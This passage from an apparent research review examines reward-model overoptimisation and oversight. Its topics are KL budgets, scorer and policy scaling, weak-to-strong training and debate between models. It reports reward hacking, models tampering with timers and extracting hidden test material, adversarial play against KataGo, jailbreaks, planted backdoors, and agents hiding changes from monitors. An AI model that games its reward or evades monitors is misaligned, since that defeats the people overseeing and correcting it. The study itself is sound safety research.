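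Karwowski and colleagues represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with less weight on later steps. The possible policies then form a many-sided solid, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which its score rises fastest. Inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true score, as long as the angle between the two reward functions' directions is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower the true score. Further training brings more turns, which makes a fall in the true score more likely, while a smaller angle makes it less likely. In the chatbot example, the angle is 45 degrees.

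This explanation leads to a rule for stopping early. The developer first estimates the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. During training, they divide each increase in proxy score by the distance the policy has moved, and stop when this rate falls below a threshold, which is the sine of that angle times the steepest rate possible without any limits. In the example, the steepest rate is 2.24 points per unit of distance and the sine of 45 degrees is 0.71, so the threshold is 1.58. The rate is 2.24 until the reply is full and 0.71 afterwards, so training stops at four facts and seven reassurances, where the true score is highest.

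The rule guards against lowering any true reward within the estimated angle, so it can stop too soon. In a letter of condolence, a reassurance might add 3 points for the reader and a fact might subtract 1. That reward is also 45 degrees from the proxy, so the rule would stop at the same point, even though replacing the remaining facts with reassurances would improve the letter.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. Without it, the true score rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires a reliable limit on the angle, which they suggest estimating from the amount of training data or from a few expensive expert judgements. They warn that the protection may disappear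 if the estimate is too low.

### The KL budget as a safeguard

Developers can cap the policy's KL divergence at a set number of nats instead of penalising it, but neither method corrects the scorer's errors.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the true score as stopping early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the true score was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty did not produce better outputs. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

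"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a KL budget that suits one method may not suit the other. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy score or the true score, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter the policy's behaviour within a small budget. KL divergence is therefore a useful guide to the amount of optimisation only when comparing runs that use the same method.

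### How the budget should grow with the data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate the right budget to the number of comparisons that a scorer learns from. In their model, there is a large collection of possible responses, and the true value of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a possible answer with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and a KL budget of K nats. The starting policy knows nothing about the true values. On average, no policy can then improve on it by more than

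σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where min means the smaller of the two quantities. The proof sets one limit for the budget and another for the data:

1. For any positive number t, an inequality from information theory limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K).
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data reveal nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those brings no expected gain.
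3. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are possible answers to a given prompt. Even a policy that always chose the best of them could not expect to gain more than σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

Both limits hold, so the smaller one determines the maximum gain. With p = 0.01, the formula gives these values:

| Comparisons | KL budget at which the two limits meet | Largest possible true gain |
|---|---|---|
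| 30,000 | 6.4 nats | 3.58σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.17σ |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 nats | 4.69σ |
| 30,000,000 | 13.3 nats | 5.16σ |

The optimisation budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. A smaller budget gives up possible improvement, while a larger one can't raise the maximum gain and leaves the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. A developer with 300,000 comparisons would need about 65 quadrillion to double the maximum gain.

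The formula sets a ceiling on the true score but does not predict that the score will fall once the budget is too large. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come close to this ceiling. Their proxy scores each response at its expected true value given the comparisons. Optimising too hard against this proxy wastes effort but doesn't lower the expected true score. That score falls only if the proxy is more confident than its data justify or biased in some other way.

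They tested the predicted growth by training reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then used best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest scores, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

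This is good evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly. The evidence for the exact square-root form is weaker. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same reward model and fit slightly better when the comparisons were noisy, although the square root fit better for the larger reward models. Aouad and colleagues did not use human preferences or train a policy. They also used the gold model to find each peak, which a developer without access to the true score could not do.

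The model also makes strong assumptions. It treats the true values as independent, so learning that one response is good reveals nothing about similar responses, whereas a real reward model learns features that many responses share. Aouad and colleagues use p as a rough stand-in for this generalisation. They also assume that the developer chooses which pairs to compare without knowing anything about their values. Online collection breaks this assumption because it can focus on promising responses revealed by earlier comparisons. A heavy-tailed distribution of true values would require a different formula.

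### Information and capacity

The ceiling on the gain comes from the scorer's limited information. It applies to any policy that learns about the true values only from those M comparisons, so it would be the same for a scorer with a trillion parameters as for one with a billion. If this were the only obstacle, making the scorer larger than the policy would not help.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that is extremely good at achieving outcomes and has a fixed objective that scores only those outcomes. The paper defines a catastrophe as an outcome much worse than the designer could expect from a policy chosen in ignorance. A robot that acts at random will probably just fall over, but a superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world to achieve it. Under the paper's conditions, avoiding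 a catastrophe requires an objective that contains an impractically large number of bits of information about what the designer wants, and the answer to a single comparison supplies at most one bit.

They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, which supports the general idea of an optimisation budget. Their theorem does not cover a scorer that developers keep correcting during training. It also does not cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating what people do, so it gives some support to Dearnaley's preference for curated examples. But the conditions describe an agent that finds the best policy for its objective, which current training methods do not guarantee.

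A scorer's capacity matters more for errors that a better fit can remove. More capacity can reduce the variance of the noise, or let the scorer learn a curve where a smaller one would learn a straight line. It may also reduce the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Kwa and colleagues' results depend on the size and pattern of the errors, which could come from too little data or too small a scorer.

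In practice, information and capacity are hard to separate. An AI judge has learned a great deal about good and bad answers from its pretraining text, which the M comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' formula do not include. A more capable judge may have learned more of this information or be better at applying it. But none of the theorems requires the scorer to be more capable than the policy. In them, the policy's ability matters only because it affects how strongly the policy can optimise the score, and they do not predict how quickly that strength grows with the policy's size.

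## What happens when the scorer or the policy grows

Dearnaley holds that a safe rater has to be much smarter than the learner. If so, a scorer should withstand far more optimisation once it is larger than the policy, and a larger policy should exploit a fixed scorer sooner. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly using parameter count as a rough stand-in for how smart a model is. The first systematic measurements date from 2022 and used models that are tiny by current standards.

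### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues wanted to follow the true score through long optimisation, which would have taken more human judgements than they could afford. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The experiment had three steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of replies to prompts, and the gold model marked whichever reply it scored higher. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept back a tenth for testing.
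2. They trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000 comparisons, in sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score along the way.

The design measures how far a scorer departs from its labeller, but not the labeller's own errors, because the gold model's outputs count as correct. Gao and colleagues call this their work's main limitation.

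One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 replies, a scorer with 12 million parameters ranked "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it ranked a sentence about tornadoes highest, scoring it 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the sponge 0.48 and the tornado sentence −0.34. Among 30,000, the scorer's top-ranked reply was about potholes, and the gold model scored it slightly higher than the sponge. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and a clear trend appears only in the average over many prompts.

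### Two curves and where they peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score R followed one curve for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In both, α sets how fast the score rises at first and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The researchers chose these forms by trying several, and the second can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. But they settled on the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

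Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

1. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the score there is α²/(4β).
2. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the score there is β × exp(α/β − 1).

(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum best-of-n score. It is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

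Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients without printing the values, so the table below uses invented coefficients to show how the formulas behave. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and solving for n gives the matching number of samples.

| Method | α | β | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.5 | 0.10 | 6.3 nats (n ≈ 1,400) | 0.63 |
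| Best-of-n | 0.5 | 0.08 | 9.8 nats (n ≈ 47,000) | 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.20 | 20 nats | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.16 | 70 nats | 1.34 |

Lowering β by a fifth raises the best-of-n peak by a quarter and the reinforcement learning peak by about half. It also lets the developer train much further with reinforcement learning before the decline begins, because the distance to that peak grows exponentially with α/β. A developer who overshoots the peak keeps some of the gain until the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-n, or about seven times for reinforcement learning.

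### Larger scorers

Scorer size mainly affected β. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single α fitted scorers of every size, while β fell roughly logarithmically with parameter count. The gold score therefore rose at about the same rate at first with every scorer, but it kept rising for longer with larger ones. Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects replies unlike those the scorer learned from. If so, the larger scorers were more robust to such replies.

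The smallest scorer was 400 times smaller than the policy, and the largest was 2.5 times as large as the policy. The coefficients changed smoothly across that range, including the point where the scorer became larger than the policy. This is evidence for a gradual version of Dearnaley's second premise, in which each increase in scorer size allows some more safe optimisation, and against a threshold. It gives no reason to think that a scorer becomes safe once it is larger than the policy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, interpret the 2022 results as showing that overoptimisation persists at every scorer size.

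A larger scorer also helps only if it has enough training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. This fits the data limit that Aouad and colleagues later proved. Gao and colleagues also guessed that two scorers with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, however they had reached that error. They found only weak evidence for this. The guess matters because developers usually choose scorers by that kind of test.

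Coste and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with open models and found the same general pattern. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their scorers had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, roughly the rate at which human raters disagree.

They then trained five copies of a scorer on the same data with different random seeds and gave each reply the lowest of the five scores, so a reply had to fool all five copies to score highly. With best-of-n sampling, they saw no overoptimisation up to 12,500 samples. Reinforcement learning also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, whereas a single scorer needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. The method still helped when the scorer was almost as large as the policy, and its benefit added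 to that of using a larger scorer.

Using five copies of one model as the rater can provide some of the robustness that Dearnaley wants from a capability gap, even though five copies are not smarter than one in any ordinary sense. But the copies share their training labels, so they will all have learned any systematic errors in those labels.

### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues also compared two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, each optimized against the scorer with 12 million. The larger policy had 500 times as many parameters as the scorer. If this gap in size drove exploitation, the larger policy's gold score should have peaked much earlier than the smaller one's, but it did not.

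The larger policy did not exploit the scorer more than the smaller one did. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger policy gained less from training, but only because it started from better replies. It also moved less far from its starting point in the same number of training steps. The results were similar with a scorer of 3 billion parameters.

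Gao and colleagues expected otherwise and offer a tentative explanation. The policy's ability enters the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty only through its old probabilities, and a larger policy may simply be a better model of the human demonstrations it learned from.

This is the best direct evidence against the idea that a more capable learner needs a more capable rater, but it is limited. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes and call this a brief exploration. They also say that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and that their scaling laws may not hold for models that are.

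Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) reported a more worrying result in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, which used simulated environments with hand-written rewards. In one of them, a policy controls a car joining a motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road, because merging slows down the more numerous cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never finished its journey.

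In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author preprint reviewing how various risks change with model size, Canale (2026) summarises the general finding that more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some settings the change was abrupt, and an agent could look fine at one level of capability but start exploiting the proxy at the next.

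The two results may be compatible, because the flaws differ. A reward model with 12 million parameters makes many errors that are easy to reach. Writing a sentence about a tornado takes no particular skill, so a small policy finds such errors about as readily as a large one. In the motorway example, parking a car to speed up everyone else is a strategy, and a network that can't represent it can't earn the reward for it. If this is right, policy size matters most for flaws that take skill to exploit. Patching a timing function and breaking into another company's servers both take skill, so the motorway result is probably a better guide than the reward model result to what happens with highly capable agents.

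The direct preference optimisation runs of Rafailov and colleagues show a third pattern, in which the largest policy degraded least. With this method a larger policy also means a larger scorer, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped. The implicit scores of the 1-billion-parameter model followed reply length much more closely than those of the larger models did, which suggests that the scorer's size mattered. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features, which then mislead it on unfamiliar replies.

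### Judges larger and smaller than the policy

Unlike any of these experiments, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varied the sizes of both the scorer and the policy over a wide range with modern AI judges. The task was writing short stories, which no program can check. All the models came from the Qwen3 family and filled three roles.

- The gold judge had 32 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit to predict which story in each pair had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.
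- The proxy judges had 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters and learned from the gold judge's verdicts on human-written stories. Each size came in two versions. An answer-only judge gave its verdict at once and learned by supervised training. A reasoning judge wrote out its thoughts first and learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the right verdict.
- The policies had 0.6, 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. At each step a policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the proxy judge compared them in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. The remaining preferences updated the policy through an online version of DPO.

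Every ten steps, the researchers saved some of the policy's stories for the gold judge to compare. They turned its verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64%, and a lead of 400 points means about 91%. The runs lasted about 460 steps. These were the six best combinations:

| Judge | Policy | Average of the five best ratings | Step of the highest rating |
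|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, answer-only | 8B | 1645 | 450 |
| 14B, answer-only | 4B | 1630 | 430 |
| 8B, answer-only | 4B | 1513 | 460 |
| 8B, reasoning | 4B | 1488 | 460 |
| 4B, answer-only | 4B | 1467 | 420 |
| 14B, reasoning | 4B | 1437 | 440 |

The 4-billion-parameter policy gained 163 points when its answer-only judge grew from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters. Judges thus keep getting more useful after they become larger than the policy, which is consistent with Dearnaley's view. The gains were less regular with reasoning judges, and the 8-billion judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

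Yet the best policy in the study learned from a judge half its size, so a developer in this setting who refused to train any policy larger than the judge would have missed the best result. Raychev and colleagues also fitted a formula to the sixteen matched runs. With answer-only judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with a rise of about 136 points, and doubling the policy's size with a rise of about 176. They warn against treating these figures as laws, since they fitted six coefficients to only sixteen runs.

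Dearnaley is worried about a policy that turns against its scorer's purpose, which isn't quite the same as a policy that earns a high rating. The later part of each run is therefore more relevant to his concern than the peak.

### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

On the fixed set of human-written stories, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges did, at every size. Anyone choosing between them by the usual test would have picked the reasoning judges. But in seven of the eight matched settings, the policies trained by answer-only judges reached higher peaks, by an average over all eight of 126 points. With judges of 4 billion parameters, the difference grew with the policy:

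| Policy | Lead of the answer-only judge at the peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the limited number of story comparisons. Each setting had one training run per judge, so the variation between runs is unknown.

More training could also make a reasoning judge more accurate but less useful. In a separate test, Raychev and colleagues trained policies with judges saved at several points in the judges' own training. The judge from step 250 produced a better policy than the one from step 300, even though it agreed with the gold judge less often (79.2% of the time, compared with 82.3%).

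One run shows ordinary overoptimisation in progress. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained by a reasoning judge of the same size reached its best gold rating, 803, at step 320. By step 460, its gold rating had fallen to 501, while its rating from its own judge had risen from 1808 to 1971. (The two ratings use different scales, so only their directions can be compared.) At that point, a policy trained by an off-the-shelf version of the same judge, which agreed with the gold judge only 60% of the time, had a slightly higher gold rating of 542. But the ratings were unstable this late in training, and ten steps earlier the first policy had been ahead.

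Of the study's results, the timing of the peaks comes closest to confirming Dearnaley's view. Under a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130. The largest policy still reached the highest peak, but it did so early and then declined. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but say their data don't establish the cause.

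The size gap doesn't explain why the reasoning judge was easier to exploit than the answer-only judge, though I expect people who blame the gap to cite this result. Both judges had 4 billion parameters, and both runs trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The answer-only judge was less accurate on the fixed test, yet the policy kept improving under it until step 450.

Steps are also an imperfect measure of optimisation. When Gao and colleagues compared their two policies at equal KL divergence, the difference in timing vanished. The larger policy in the story experiment might have moved further per step. Raychev and colleagues recovered KL figures for most of these runs, but earlier processing had altered some of the figures, and they don't trust them enough to determine whether it did.

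Part of the reason a more accurate judge can train a worse policy is the familiar weakness of fixed test sets, which Lyu and colleagues also met with their judges of maths answers. Two judges with the same error rate can also do different amounts of damage, depending on which pairs they get wrong. Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that the reasoning judge, which was rewarded only for its final verdict, may have learned lines of reasoning that work on the training stories but fail on others. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself does harm.

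### How far to trust the gold judge

The ranking depends entirely on the gold judge, as no people judged the stories. The gold judge is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it might favour policies trained by judges that resemble it. Raychev and colleagues had a different judge, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, compare 80 pairs of stories from the policies' best checkpoints. It chose the answer-only side in 42 pairs (52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%), which neither confirms the advantage nor rules it out.

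Some of what the study counts as quality may also be reward hacking that the gold judge and the judges trained from it both reward. In the run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and an answer-only judge of the same size, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. A person who read ten of them would surely object, but a judge that compares two stories at a time has little chance of detecting the repetition, and the gold judge rated this policy highly.

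The same doubt applies to the gains from larger judges. The proxy judges learned to imitate the gold judge, and a larger model from the same family is likely to imitate it better. The gains are good evidence that larger scorers follow their labeller more closely, as in the 2022 experiment. Neither experiment could test whether larger scorers also come closer to what readers want.

### Whether size brings robustness

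The clearest case of a much weaker opponent exploiting a flaw in a very capable system comes from Go. KataGo, a Go program, plays well above the level of the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze a copy of KataGo and used reinforcement learning to train an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

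The opponent played poorly enough that human amateurs could easily beat it, but it beat KataGo by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups. KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until too late. The trick also worked on other superhuman programs that the opponent had never had access to, and strong human players learned to use it without a computer's help. After KataGo's developers trained it on such games, attackers could still exploit the underlying weakness.

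KataGo met the requirement for a rater in Dearnaley's second premise, since it was far better at Go than its opponent, but the opponent still found a flaw. This supports his fear that reinforcement learning will exploit a fixed target, but it undermines his account of what would make a target safe. General skill and resistance to a dedicated search for flaws seem to be different properties, much as accuracy and usefulness were for the story judges. The comparison with language model training is limited, because the attackers could query KataGo's network while choosing moves and could train for as long as they needed. A language model in training usually gets only a score, for a limited number of steps, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

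Canale has tried to measure whether larger language models are harder to defend. He asks how the effort needed to bring some failure below a fixed rate grows with the number of parameters N. One of his measurements uses public data on classifiers built from the Pythia models. An attacker alters a text to make the classifier mislabel it, and the defender trains the classifier on successful attacks. The classifier's position is fairly close to that of a scorer under attack from a policy.

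The compute the defender needed to keep attacks below a 10% success rate grew as N to the power 0.60, where N is the classifier's size (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A classifier ten times larger needed about four times as much defensive training. Pretraining compute grows faster than that, so defensive training shrank as a fraction of pretraining compute as classifiers grew. Canale fixed his method of analysis before looking at the results, which makes the figure more credible than most in this area.

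However, it holds the attacker's target fixed. In the paper's review section, Canale reports that in the same data source, attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders gained from adversarial training. That is a problem for a scorer when the policy it scores grows along with it.

The evidence is mixed on whether size helps without such defensive training. In one study in Canale's review, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) had no relation to size within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In another, models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion. A jailbreak that fills the prompt with examples of bad behaviour needed fewer examples to work on larger models. Several studies also found larger models more prone to flattery, which is undesirable in a model used as a judge.

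Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour, in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When he knew the trigger, he removed the backdoor with between 128 and 256 training examples. Safety training that did not target the trigger failed at four of the five sizes. Knowing the flaw helped more than adding parameters, both here and when Zhao and colleagues repaired judges that accepted empty answers, where they knew which answers to add to the training data.

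### Beyond the sizes that anyone has measured

The largest scorer used to train a policy in these scaling experiments had 14 billion parameters, and the largest policy had 8 billion. None of the experiments varied the sizes of both scorer and policy at frontier scale and also had people judge the results over a long training run. Canale found no paper that directly measures how the effort needed to control a given risk grows with model size. Most of the related work he reviewed compares two to five sizes, and much of it stops at 70 billion parameters.

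The gap is most serious for policy size. Gao and colleagues excluded deliberate manipulation of the scorer because their models weren't capable of it. Models such as o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol have since tampered with timers and extracted hidden test material. Neither of the two 2022 models could do anything of the kind, so a developer can infer very little from comparing them about whether the next model will manipulate its scorer more.

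Extending the existing trends to larger models is risky for a mathematical reason too. Suppose the effort needed to keep a scorer safe is 100 × √N + N^1.2, with N in billions of parameters. Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters multiplies the effort by 3.3, so a researcher would conclude that larger models need less effort per parameter. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 billion multiplies it by 10.2, because the second term is now the larger one. Canale proves that whenever effort is a sum of such terms, measurements on small models understate how fast it grows for large ones. A flaw that only a very capable policy can exploit would behave like the second term, and would barely affect the results of an experiment that stopped at 14 billion parameters.

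## Whether a weaker judge can oversee a stronger model

Dearnaley's second premise, that a safe rater must be much smarter than the learner, fails if judging an output is sufficiently easier than producing it. How much easier it is depends on the task.

### Tasks that are easy or hard to check

A program searching for a 50-line formal proof, with 20 possible moves at each line, faces 20⁵⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁵, and nearly all of them fail. A proof checker, which Dearnaley thought might be an exception to his argument, only has to test the 50 lines it receives, and that takes no mathematical insight. Someone still has to make sure the formal statement means what the developer intended, because the checker confirms only that the proof establishes that statement.

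Go has a similar asymmetry. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that no human player can tell AlphaZero which move to make next, but it is easy to work out who has won a finished game. Judging the winner was enough to train the program to a superhuman level.

Judging long-term advice is about as hard as giving it, and much harder than writing something that sounds wise. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job and retrain as a nurse. Any competent model can write a convincing reply in seconds. To find out whether the advice was good, a judge would have to wait years and then compare the person's life with the one they would have had otherwise, which nobody can observe. A judge who has to score the reply today can only forecast, as the adviser did.

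A weaker judge has a good chance of overseeing a stronger model when every bad output must contain a fault that the judge can confirm with little effort, using information available at the time of scoring. Mathematical proofs meet this condition, because an invalid proof has at least one line that breaks a rule, and a checker can find it immediately. Career advice does not, since bad advice may contain no false sentences and its consequences come long after the score.

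*Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that AI judges reject a smaller share of wrong answers as the model writing them becomes more capable. This supports Dearnaley's worry about capable learners. But the paper also casts doubt on his remedy, because when stronger models wrote the answers, GPT-4o had less of an advantage over a judge with 7 billion parameters, and neither judge helped much.

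Recognizing a correct answer is sometimes harder than producing one. A model that makes many attempts at a hard question may produce a correct answer that no available judge can pick out. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, a method for combining several weak judges. Weaver narrowed the gap between producing correct answers and picking them out by 14.5% on average on graduate-level science questions and other tests.

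AI researchers Stephen McAleer and Noam Brown disagree about whether weaker models can monitor capable agents. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Brown presented McAleer's slides in his absence and said where he disagreed. McAleer thinks small, trustworthy monitors are unlikely to work at scale because the agents will eventually outsmart them. Brown considers this a valid concern, but thinks a weaker model may still be able to monitor a stronger one because monitoring is the easier task.

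The two researchers could each be right about different agents. Noticing that a program has altered a timer is easier than writing fast code for a graphics chip. But the monitor's task gets harder if the agent hides the alteration among hundreds of ordinary-looking lines. Neither researcher offered measurements of how often this would defeat a monitor.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

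A weak supervisor could label examples to train a stronger model, which would then do the scoring. For this to work, the stronger model must learn what the supervisor meant without also learning its mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this happens, using OpenAI models that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

1. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task, then had it label new examples.
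2. They fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

They measured success by how much of the gap in accuracy the weak labels recovered:

(larger model with weak labels − small model) / (larger model with correct labels − small model)

Suppose the small model scores 60%, and the larger model scores 70% when trained on the small model's labels and 80% when trained on correct ones. The weak labels have then recovered half of the gap between 60% and 80%.

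On 22 language classification tests, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size. Recovery was lowest in reward modelling, where the models had to predict which ChatGPT reply people would prefer. It was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the difference in compute was fairly small.

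Burns and colleagues think a strong model can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned most of the relevant concepts in pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which concept to use. Larger models trained on the supervisor's labels also copied fewer of its errors than smaller models did. This is a better result than the simple account of supervised training predicts, which is that a model reproduces the mistakes in its examples at their original rate.

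The students still learned some of their supervisors' errors. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within one pass through the data. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, helped a great deal on the language tests. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. Training models of intermediate size in sequence, each on the previous one's labels, helped in chess but not in reward modelling.

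The weak result on reward modelling matters most here, because RLHF relies on reward models. However, Burns and colleagues used models from 2023 and didn't train a policy against any of the resulting reward models. They also warn that their test may have been too easy, because the strong models had been pretrained on plenty of human-level work, and no such text would exist for a superhuman skill.

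### Giving the judge an argument to check

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to make hard outputs easier to check. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, which may be a person, decides which answer is right. The judge may be unable to find an error in a long argument but able to confirm it once the opposing model points it out.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a weaker model can judge a stronger one, using nine sets of two-answer questions. Copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models. For comparison, the judges also answered the questions alone and in a format called consultancy, where they questioned a single model that argued for the right answer half the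 time and the wrong one otherwise.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy throughout, but consultancy is a weak baseline because half of the consultants argue for something false. When the debaters had read an article that the judge couldn't see, debate clearly helped compared with answering alone, except with the weakest judge. Judges did better still when they read the article themselves. When everyone had the same information, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and made no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.0, while the weakest judge did better alone.

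In a variation closer to real training, the strong model argued for the answer it believed was right. When it argued alone, as a consultant, it convinced the judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When it faced an opponent, the judges became much better at rejecting wrong answers, although they also rejected right answers slightly more often. This tradeoff is good for a scorer, because rewarding a wrong answer harms a policy's training more than failing to reward a right one.

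Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps. In their format, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a critic is free to agree or disagree with it. They measured judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The gains in this table are in percentage points, compared with a judge who hears only from the proposer:

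| Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 122B | Qwen3.5, 35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss, 120B | gpt-oss, 20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 35B | Qwen3, 4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

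The last two results are indistinguishable from no effect. Debate could help despite a wide gap in problem-solving ability, as it did with Gemini 3 Flash, which solved only an eighth of the puzzles itself. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at judging correctness, and judges checked much less once they had a critic.

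Where debate helped, it cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can't establish a general rule. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post on the study, objected that a critic who may agree with the proposer is more like a grader's assistant than an opponent. The reply accepted that the format was not adversarial.

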